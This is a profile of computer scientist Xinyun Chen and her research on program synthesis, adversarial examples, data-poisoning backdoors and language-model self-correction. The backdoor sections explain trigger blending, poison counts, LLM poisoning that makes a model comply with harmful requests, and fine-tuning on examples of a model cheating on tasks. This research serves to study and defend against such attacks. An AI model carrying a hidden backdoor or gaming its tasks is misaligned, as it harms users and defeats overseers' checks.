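# Xinyun Chen: research on machine learning attacks, code and reasoning, and views on LLM agents

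## Career, and the early work on programs that write programs (2013 to 2022)

Xinyun Chen is a computer scientist who works on neural networks that write programs, attacks against machine learning systems, and how reliably language models reason. She earned a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, worked at Google DeepMind, and reportedly moved to Meta in the summer of 2025. She co-taught two Berkeley courses on LLM agents. Nearly all her papers are joint work, one of them with 25 co-authors, so a result in a paper is only weak evidence of what Chen herself thinks. Her own opinions appear in a handful of research statements, talk abstracts and lectures.

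A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to write text or code. An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM acts over several steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Program synthesis, the subject of Chen's doctorate, means automatically producing a program from a specification, such as a few inputs and their expected outputs, a description in English, or a table with an empty cell.

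### Career

Chen was a competitive programmer at school and won a gold medal in the China district of the 2012 Asia-Pacific Informatics Olympiad. From 2013 to 2017 she studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where she ranked first of thirty in her honours class. By 2016, while still an undergraduate, she was publishing with Dawn Song, a computer security and machine learning researcher at Berkeley. She started a PhD there under Song in August 2017, and within months she published a paper on hiding a backdoor in a model through its training data.

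Chen received the Facebook Fellowship in 2020. According to her fellowship profile, Facebook Research's *Xinyun Chen*, she had by then interned at Facebook AI Research and Google Brain, and she wanted to open programming up to ordinary users and make machine learning models more secure and trustworthy. She finished her doctorate in May 2022 and went on to Google, where she worked on code and reasoning in language models. On her Google Research page, *Xinyun Chen*, she writes that she wants to "push forward the reasoning and generalization capabilities of neural networks".

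The move to Meta is less well documented. The source is Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025), a 26 August article that used LinkedIn data to report at least ten previously unreported hires from DeepMind since July. People fill in their own LinkedIn entries, so the data is decent evidence of an employer but of little else. Chen's present title and duties remain unclear. Song joined Meta too, in June 2026, as a vice president for AI research, according to *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026).

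Several researchers share the name Xinyun Chen. The disambiguation page *Xinyun Chen* on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists this Chen's papers alongside other people's work on queueing theory, hospital simulation and smart-grid encryption.

### Running a program before it is finished

In *Learning-Based Program Synthesis*, the abstract of a talk at Princeton, Chen (2022) wrote that having machines write programs is useful because many people who are not software developers now need to program, and learning how takes a long time. Song's group gave a longer list of reasons in *Deep Learning for Program Synthesis*, from data cleaning to the discovery of new algorithms, and called the problem "a good step towards solving AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

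Chen's early papers rely heavily on the idea that a partly written program can already run, and that its output can guide the next line. Programmers work this way all the time, but most neural networks that wrote programs in 2018 did not. In the usual design, an encoder turned the example inputs and outputs into a list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the program symbol by symbol with those numbers as its only information about the task. The program did not run until it was complete.

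That design could handle simple text transformations in spreadsheets, but it did worse on Karel, a teaching language from the 1980s in which short programs steer a robot around a grid, picking up markers and putting them down. Karel has conditions and loops, so what a line does depends on where the robot is when the line runs. Training was also difficult because many different programs do the same job, and standard training penalises all of them except the one in the data. An earlier group had reduced this problem with reinforcement learning, rewarding any complete program that gave the right outputs, and had reached about 77% accuracy.

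Chen, Liu and Song (2019), in *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, observed that a task's input and output are both states of the grid, so a network that can generate code to get from one to the other can do the same for any two states, including one halfway through. Each example is a pair (*s*, *o*), where *s* is the current state and *o* is the target state. The network takes all the pairs and returns a single statement. The algorithm runs that statement on every *s*, replaces each *s* with the resulting state, leaves *o* unchanged, and calls the network again. It stops when the network returns an end symbol.

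In a small case, a robot stands on cell 1 of a row, facing cell 2, and should end on cell 2. In example A, there is a marker on cell 1 at the start, and there should be no marker at the end. In example B, there is no marker at the start, and there should be one on cell 1 at the end.

| Code written and run | State in example A | State in example B |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | robot on 1, marker on 1 | robot on 1, no marker |
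| condition: `markersPresent()` | true | false |
| if true: `pickMarker()` | robot on 1, no marker | unchanged |
| if false: `putMarker()` | unchanged | robot on 1, marker on 1 |
| then, for both: `move()` | robot on 2, no marker (finished) | robot on 2, marker on 1 (finished) |

The second row matters most. Once the condition exists, the algorithm evaluates it on both examples and separates them by the result. The network then writes the "true" branch given only example A and the "false" branch given only example B, so neither example affects the other's branch. The algorithm then recombines the examples, and in both of them the robot is one step short of its goal. Loops require little extra work, since "while C, do B" means "if C holds, do B and then start again".

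Training the network this way required intermediate states, which the dataset did not include. Chen and colleagues obtained them by running the known correct programs and recording the grid after each statement. They also added pairs in which the current state already matched the desired one, labelled with the end symbol, so that the network would learn when to stop.

The dataset had about 1.1 million randomly generated programs for training and 2,500 for testing. Each task came with five examples as its specification and a sixth held back, and a program counted as correct if it got all six right. Execution guidance raised accuracy from 71.91% to 85.08% with ordinary supervised training, and from 77.12% to 86.04% with reinforcement learning added.

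In the paper's second technique, Chen and her coauthors trained fifteen copies of the network from different random starting points, ran every program the copies produced on the five given examples, and discarded those that failed. From the remaining programs, they chose either the shortest or the most common. This raised the older reinforcement learning method's accuracy from 77.12% to 84.84% without execution guidance. Both techniques together reached 92.00%, so the second alone provided about half of the total gain.

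The new method did no better than the old one on the share of programs identical to the reference program. The best combined system scored 45.64%, against 47.08% for the older supervised method with fifteen copies. The authors replied that the reference programs are random samples and often longer than necessary. This seems a reasonable defense, since a user wants a program that works, whether or not it matches a random one. A more serious worry is that the test uses only six small grids, so a program can pass it and still differ from the intended program on a seventh.

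Other researchers had already run partly written database queries in 2018 to discard those that raised an error or returned nothing. Chen and colleagues went further by using the new state produced by execution as the network's next input. Researchers call this sort of information execution feedback, which includes outputs, error messages and failed tests.

The method works only if the unfinished program can run, and unfinished C code usually can't because it won't compile. In *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, Chen, Song and Tian (2021) got round this by training a network to approximate what the unfinished code would do, and reached 55.2% accuracy on simple C programs a few dozen symbols long. LEGO, a question-answering system with Chen among its nine authors, took a similar approach the same year for databases with missing facts, where an exact query would lack information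 it needed. The drawback is that a learned interpreter, unlike a real one, can be wrong about the state of the grid.

The other approach is to complete the program, run it, and then fix it. In *Synthesize, Execute and Debug* (2020), Gupta, Christensen and colleagues, including Chen, gave a second network the execution results and had it repair the first network's program. Chen returned to this approach with language models in the 2023 Self-Debug paper.

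### Rewriting solutions, and handing work to a symbolic machine

Chen and Yuandong Tian, then at Facebook AI Research, introduced NeuRewriter in *Learning to Perform Local Rewriting for Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). The system starts with a complete solution, usually a poor one, and improves it piece by piece. At each step, one network picks a region of the solution and another picks a rule for rewriting it. Reinforcement learning trains both networks based on how much the rewrites improve the solution.

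In the expression *a* + (*b* − *b*), the first network might pick the bracket and the second the rule that anything minus itself is zero, which leaves *a* + 0. Another round leaves *a*. For delivery routes, a rewrite moves one stop to a different place in the tour. The solution is valid after every rewrite, so the process can stop at any point, unlike writing a program from left to right. On expression simplification, NeuRewriter beat the simplifier inside Z3, a widely used automated reasoning tool from Microsoft. The networks learned where and when to use the rewriting rules, but people still had to supply them.

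Two papers from 2020 split the work between a neural network and a conventional program, because networks of the time were good with language and bad at arithmetic. One of them, by Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues, introduced the Neural Symbolic Reader. Given a match report that mentions field goals of 43 and 28 yards, the system might be asked how much longer the first one was. One part of the network encodes the passage and the question, and another writes a short program, in effect "difference of 43 and 28", taking both numbers from the text. An ordinary executor then runs the program and returns 15. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the system beat earlier methods by 25.5 percentage points when trained on all the annotated programs. Writing those annotations takes a lot of work, and most question-answering data contains only the answers.

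The neural-symbolic stack machine, by almost the same team, addressed a different weakness. SCAN is a benchmark that tests whether a system can translate commands in a tiny artificial English into actions, such as turning "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Networks that did perfectly on the training commands often failed on longer ones, or on familiar words in new combinations. In Chen's system, the network only chooses operations, such as putting a word on a stack or combining the items on top of it, and a symbolic machine carries them out exactly. The machine handles nested phrases the same way at any depth, so longer commands are not a problem. The system scored 100% on SCAN's generalisation tests without being trained on examples of correct operation sequences. The score is less surprising than it looks, because SCAN's commands have exactly the nested structure that a stack is designed to handle,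 whereas ordinary English is much messier.

Chen drew a general lesson from this work in *Deep Learning for Program Synthesis from Diverse Specifications*, her research statement for a 2021 programme for early-career researchers. She granted that language models could sometimes write moderately complicated code, but argued that "large-scale training does not automatically result in the capability of complex reasoning". Her remedy was the one above, a network joined to a module that writes and runs programs. This was her own view, and developments over the next few years strongly challenged it.

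### Spreadsheets and programming contests

Two projects took program synthesis beyond toy problems. The first predicted spreadsheet formulas. Earlier systems had treated each row as a separate input-output example and ignored the headers. Real spreadsheets are less tidy, and their headers often indicate which formula is needed. If a column is headed "Score" and the row below the last number contains the word "Total", the empty cell almost certainly needs a sum. In *SpreadsheetCoder*, Chen, Maniatis, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a large collection of spreadsheets to read the surrounding table by rows and by columns, including headers, and write the formula for the target cell. The method uses the table as an incomplete specification and does not rely on partial execution.

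SpreadsheetCoder's first suggestion was exactly right 42.51% of the time. Ignoring cell references, the formula was right 57.41% of the time, so a good part of the error came from choosing the wrong cells. An error rate above 50% is acceptable for suggestions that users can freely ignore, though it would not be for most software. Google built the system into Google Sheets, where it helped 82% more users compose formulas than the older rule-based system did. That figure doesn't show what share of all users either system helped.

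The second project was AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, which Chen worked on as an intern. The paper, by Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), has 26 authors, 13 of whom share first authorship. Chen is listed fifteenth and is not one of the 13.

Programming contest problems come as a page of English with a couple of worked examples, and solving one may require a real algorithmic idea. AlphaCode's language model was trained on a large body of public code and then on past contest problems. Any single program it wrote was very likely to be wrong, so the system sampled up to a million programs for each problem. It ran them all on the worked examples and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99%. That could still leave thousands of programs, many of them equivalent, while the evaluation rules allowed only ten submissions. A separate model therefore generated new test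 inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave identical outputs on them, which didn't require knowing the correct outputs. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each of the largest groups.

AlphaCode's method largely resembles that of the fifteen Karel networks of 2019. Both generated many candidate programs, ran them on the given examples, and used agreement to choose among those that remained. The Karel vote counted identical programs, whereas AlphaCode grouped programs that behaved identically, which works better when many programs can differ only in their variable names.

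In simulated entries to ten contests on the site Codeforces, AlphaCode reached an estimated average rank in the top 54% of contestants, slightly below the middle of the field. The result is mixed evidence for Chen's 2021 claim. A model trained at scale did produce working solutions to problems that call for reasoning, but finding those solutions required generating an enormous number of attempts and running them on a machine.

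AI systems have since surpassed AlphaCode's rank. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

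## Attacks on machine learning models, and the 2017 backdoor paper

Alongside her work on program synthesis, Chen published research on attacks that make machine learning systems fail. Some attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to exploit mistakes a trained model already makes. For instance, an image can be changed so slightly that a person notices nothing but the model gets it wrong. In data poisoning, the attacker instead adds or changes training data so that the model learns something its owner never intended. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

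### Fooling a model from the outside

To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually works out how each pixel affects the model's output, then shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. This requires the model's internal parameters, which companies often keep private. Without them, an attacker can build the image against a different model and hope that it also fools the private one. Earlier work had shown that such images often transfer between models, but had mostly tested small pictures such as handwritten digits.

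In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one network would also fool others. They used five well-known image networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. These attacks transferred well, and networks other than the one attacked classified only 5% to 39% of the altered images correctly. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a particular wrong label, which the researchers chose to be far from the truth. These attacks worked every time on the network they were built against, but the other networks gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time.

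Part of the explanation is geometric. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a network divides that space into regions, one for each label. Liu and colleagues plotted these regions on a flat slice through the point for a photograph of an anemone fish. The region labelled "anemone fish" had nearly the same outline for all five networks, so a change that moves the image out of that region for one network usually does so for the others. Further out, the networks assigned different wrong labels. This makes it much easier to cause some error on an unknown network than a specific one. A slice through one photograph is weak evidence for a general rule, and Liu and colleagues call it a partial explanation.

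Their solution was to attack several networks at once. They searched for a change that raised the target label's average probability across four networks, then tested the changed image on a fifth. They reasoned that a change that works on four networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. The unseen network now gave the target label 11% to 46% of the time. These images needed larger pixel changes than the single-network ones, about 30 against 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, but larger changes alone had not helped the single-network attack. For untargeted attacks, using several networks required smaller changes than before, and the unseen network labeled at most 6% of the images correctly.

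The researchers also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service, without knowing its model or training data. Of the targeted images built against four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture and 18% received labels close to the target. For images built against a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so they had to judge by eye which labels were close to the target.

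In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked systems that caption parts of a picture or answer questions about it. With full access to the models, they succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though these systems first pick out the relevant part of the image, which might have offered some protection. On the two question-answering models, success fell to 7.8% and 4.6% when the target answer did not suit the question. For example, no attack they tried made a model answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?". The models had learned which answers go with which questions, and altering the picture rarely overrode that.

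### A backdoor made from a few photographs

Chen was the first author of *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), written with Chang Liu, Bo Li, Kimberly Lu and Dawn Song. The paper's main example is a building that uses face recognition to open its doors. The attacker wants the system to mistake them for an employee with access, and can slip some photographs into the training set, perhaps because they work on the team that collects the data.

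The attacker controls only those photographs and the names attached to them. They do not know the network's design, have not seen the rest of the training data, and cannot interfere with the training. To avoid detection, they must add only a few photographs that look normal, and the finished system must still recognise everyone else.

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key and tested two kinds. The first is a single input, such as one photograph of the attacker's face. The attacker adds a few copies to the training set under the target employee's name, each with a little random noise to imitate differences between cameras. The network only has to memorise one face under the wrong name, and five copies were enough. In ten trials, the attack worked on every test image.

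The second kind of key is a pattern, such as a pair of glasses or a cartoon, which the attacker adds to photographs of many people. The network then identifies anyone who shows up with the pattern as the target employee. This kind of key is more useful to an attacker because several people can share it, but it is harder to teach because the network has to respond to the pattern on any face.

An obvious cartoon across a face would give the attack away, so the authors blended the pattern into the photograph with a weighted average:

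new pixel = α × pattern pixel + (1 − α) × face pixel

Suppose a pixel in the face has a brightness of 200 and the matching pixel in the pattern has a brightness of 50. With α = 0.2, the result is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170, which is modestly darker. With α = 0.02, it is 197, an almost invisible change, and with α = 1, the pattern replaces the face. For glasses, the formula applies only to the pixels they cover. The attacker can use a small α in the training photographs, which somebody might inspect, and a large one when facing the system at the door, because a network that has learned to react to a faint pattern reacts more strongly to a clear one.

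The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The researchers trained one network, DeepID, from scratch on the poisoned data. For the other, VGG-Face, they retrained only the last layer and kept 37 layers that its makers had already trained on clean faces. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target's name with a probability above 0.85.

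| Key | α in training | α at test | DeepID: poisoned images, success | VGG-Face: poisoned images, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | none | none | 5, 100% | 5, 100% |
| Random coloured dots | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115, 97.43% | 11, 99.86% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon | 0.05 | 0.2 | 230, 95.70% | 1,154, 92.70% |
| Purple sunglasses, fully visible | 1 | 1 | 57, about 90% | 230, 93.13% |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 0.2 | 1 | 57, above 90% | 1,154, 95.12% |

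The paper's main claim is that around 50 poisoned images give a success rate above 90%. This is true of the purple sunglasses on DeepID, but the result depends heavily on the pattern. With large black-framed glasses, blended just as faintly, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7.25%. The authors suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. The attack needed 577 images before every pair of glasses tested passed 90% on DeepID.

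Fifty-seven images are only about 0.01% of the dataset, but they are all labeled with one person's name. The dataset has on average fewer than 470 images per person, so more than a tenth of the photographs under the target's name would typically show the pattern. A reviewer who looked through the images one person at a time would therefore have a better chance of noticing it than one might expect from the 0.01% figure.

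Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. DeepID scored 97.83% when trained on clean data and between 97.5% and 98% after the attacks with glasses. Glasses other than the ones chosen for the attack never triggered the backdoor.

### Real glasses, and the defences that failed

To test whether the attack worked with real glasses, Chen and colleagues asked five friends to put on a pair of reading glasses and a pair of sunglasses, and photographed each friend from five angles. They tested the network on each person in turn, after poisoning the training set with the other four people's photographs and up to 180 digitally edited ones.

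With the sunglasses, two people fooled DeepID in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, while the other three never reached 100%, even with 200. With the reading glasses, all five fooled it in at least 20% of their photographs after 80 poisoned images. An attacker who can try several angles may need only one to work. But edited images were not enough by themselves, so the attacker has to supply real photographs of people wearing the glasses. A test with five friends and fifty photographs can show that a physical backdoor is possible, but it is too small to estimate how often one would work.

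Chen and colleagues tested three defences. Counting the images under each name did not help, because the clean dataset was already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image caught none of the poisoned ones in the two attacks they tested. Starting from a network trained on clean faces, as with VGG-Face, made the faint sunglasses attack much harder but the random pattern attack easier, and the network was no safer against real glasses.

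The first two defences are crude, and neither looks for a feature shared by many images with the same name. Chen and her co-authors knew of no defence designed for this kind of backdoor at the time. Their results show that basic data cleaning is not enough, but they don't show how well a purpose-built detector would do. The team tested only one task on one dataset, and did not test a working door system.

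### BadNets, and who controls the training

Four months earlier, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had described neural network backdoors planted by a much more powerful attacker. In its main scenario, a customer pays a malicious outside company to train a network. The company can change the data, the training settings or the network's parameters directly, as long as the result passes the customer's accuracy test. The attack on handwritten digits worked even when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training data. That is still a far larger share than Chen's insider could hope to add, but a company that runs the whole training process has little reason to use fewer.

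Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. To test whether a backdoor would survive retraining, they took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on Swedish ones. Its accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, so some of the backdoor survived.

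*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) credits BadNets with the first poisoning of a deep network. This gives BadNets slightly too much credit, since Chen and colleagues cite two other groups who had already done it with full knowledge of the model and its data. The contribution of Chen's paper was to show how little an attacker needs. Customers can protect themselves from a BadNets attacker by training their own networks, but that doesn't protect them from a dishonest colleague who collects the training photographs.

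Owners can also hide a watermark in a network to identify stolen copies. In *REFIT* (2019), Chen, Wenxiao Wang and colleagues found that a thief with only limited training data could remove several types of watermark without much loss of performance. Chen was also one of nine co-authors on *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2022), a survey led by Micah Goldblum that covers research on poisoning, backdoors and defences.

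### Poisoning language models

The face recognition attack depended on an insider, but an outsider can attempt something similar against a language model, because much of its training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. For years, researchers described the amount of poisoned text an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data. This made attacks on large models seem difficult, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to write.

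*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

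The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The team found the same pattern when they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

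Chen's 2017 paper had already found that a few dozen poisoned examples in a dataset of hundreds of thousands could be enough to plant a backdoor. But it did not vary the amount of clean data, so it could not show whether the number of poisoned examples mattered or their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues showed that the number matters far more, at least in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Two other findings from 2017 also held for language models. The backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger, and phrases that merely resembled it rarely activated the backdoor.

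It is less clear how long these backdoors last. Companies train a language model further before releasing it, and the 2025 team did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive a realistic version of that further training. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

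In those experiments, adding clean data did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data strengthens it. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

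Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task, continuing a list of numbers, with the name. From those examples alone, training has no way to tell which of the two goes with German, and it tends to settle on the task. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model. For clean examples that match the poisoned ones exactly except for the trigger, the strength of the backdoor is

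L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and a is much the smaller. With the authors' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The formula also implies that clean data cannot make up for having too few poisoned examples.

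The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of a model cheating on its tasks, each paired with an instruction simply to get a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The figure rose to 15.7% when only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal instruction.

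Chen's face experiments could not have revealed this effect, because every poisoned training set also contained a huge number of clean faces without the key, and that contrast helps a network pick out the trigger. Clarke's language experiments only fine-tuned small models, so nobody yet knows how much the effect matters when a company trains a large model from scratch. If the effect also occurs there, a company that checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could approve a batch that creates a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data.

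## When language models fail at reasoning, and when feedback helps (2023 to 2025)

After joining Google in 2022, Chen returned to an idea from her doctorate, that running a program helps to find its errors. By then a single language model could write the program, read the result and attempt the repair. In 2023 she co-wrote two papers on whether models can fix their own mistakes. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that models can repair their own code. Six months later, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that revision made answers to reasoning questions worse. Differences in the information the model receives before it revises mostly explain these seemingly contradictory results.

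### Debugging with and without tests

Self-Debug uses a prompt with a few worked examples and requires no retraining. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, the model explains the code in plain language, and a feedback message indicates whether the program is correct. If it is wrong, the model writes a new version. The process repeats until the feedback is positive or ten rounds have passed, though most successful repairs took three or fewer.

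In the paper's worked example, someone wants to know which customers in a database have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The first query selects orders with either status, and explaining it in words reveals that it doesn't match the question. The second selects single orders with both statuses, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps the names that appear in both lists.

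The feedback can simply state whether the program is right or wrong. If the task comes with unit tests, which pair an input with the output a correct program should give, the feedback can also show which test failed and how. The model can add its own explanation of the code, or a line-by-line trace of the program's execution that it writes without running the code.

Chen and her co-authors used two benchmarks that include tests. TransCoder has 560 C++ programs to translate into Python, with ten tests each. MBPP has 500 short Python tasks with three tests each, and the model is given only one of the three. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the best type of feedback in each case.

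| Benchmark and model | First attempt | After debugging, tests run | After debugging, tests not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 92.5 | 83.9 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 80.6 | 76.4 |

The TransCoder results make the method look better than it is. The model sees all ten tests, and success means passing those same tests, so it can stop exactly when it has succeeded. The gains of about 7 to 9 points on MBPP are more convincing because two of the tests are hidden from the model.

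When models debugged their code without running the tests, the gains ranged from zero to about 5 points. Having Codex judge its code without explaining it lowered its MBPP score from 61.4% to 57.6%. On Spider, a set of database questions with no tests, debugging raised Codex's score from 81.3% to 84.1% but GPT-4's only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

### Revising with no new information

Huang and Chen's paper is about intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information about whether the answer was right. The researchers asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). All figures are percentages of correct answers.

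| Model and benchmark | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revision guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
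| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column explains why earlier studies reported such optimistic results. They checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right, so a correct answer could never become wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the model could try each option until it reached the correct one. This method requires having the correct answers in advance, which would make the model unnecessary.

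Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct one wrong than a wrong one correct. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They suggested that asking a model to look for problems may also push it towards another plausible option, which would explain the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA.

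Some of the smaller drops mean little, because only GPT-3.5 was tested on the full test sets. The other models answered 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 for HotpotQA, so GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84% to 83% is a difference of two questions. Revision didn't help that model, but the data don't show that it did much damage.

The researchers tried three versions of the prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none beat the models' first answers. The wording did matter, however. After one revision, Llama-2's maths score ranged from 43.5% to 58% depending on the prompt, so a better-worded prompt might still improve on the first answer.

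Huang and colleagues also traced one of the earlier successes to a weak prompt. In that study, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback made clear that it had to use all of them. Revision raised the share of concepts used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

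The two papers are compatible because a failed test gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the code. Huang and colleagues cite Self-Debug as a good use of outside feedback. GPT-4 still improved by 3.6 points on MBPP without running tests, which fits this explanation less well. A likely reason is that the task description included one test, and the model could check its code against it by reading. Feedback may therefore help when the model has something reliable to check its answer against, even if it doesn't run anything.

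### Debate or a simple vote

Another proposal was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues compared it with self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and picks the most common one. Chen's 2019 Karel system chose among programs in much the same way.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer. A debate among three copies reached 83.2% after six responses and 83.0% after nine. Voting among independent answers reached 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine. Since voting did better with the same number of responses, the improvement from debate probably came from having several attempts to choose from.

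This result came from one model on one benchmark, but later work largely supports it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate improved small models' scores by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three question-answering benchmarks, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. Debate did correct some mistakes that a vote would have kept. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%.

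### Self-correction in newer models

Within a year of the 2023 paper, researchers had trained a model to correct itself better. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that the model scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt than on its first on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training also cut the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 15.8% to 1.4%. This addressed the main problem that Huang and colleagues had found, though it took special training rather than a prompt.

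Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, often appear to check their work before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what came after the first answer in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. The checking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

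That is a small benefit where there was previously a loss. The method also misses any mistake that a model corrects before giving its first answer, so it probably understates how much reasoning models correct themselves. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that one small reasoning model was similarly steady, changing 2% to 6% of its answers, while comparable models without reasoning training changed 42% to 90%.

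The most direct challenge comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test on newer models. Averaged across models, revision improved results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on a logic task called SAT, which asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Such a set can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

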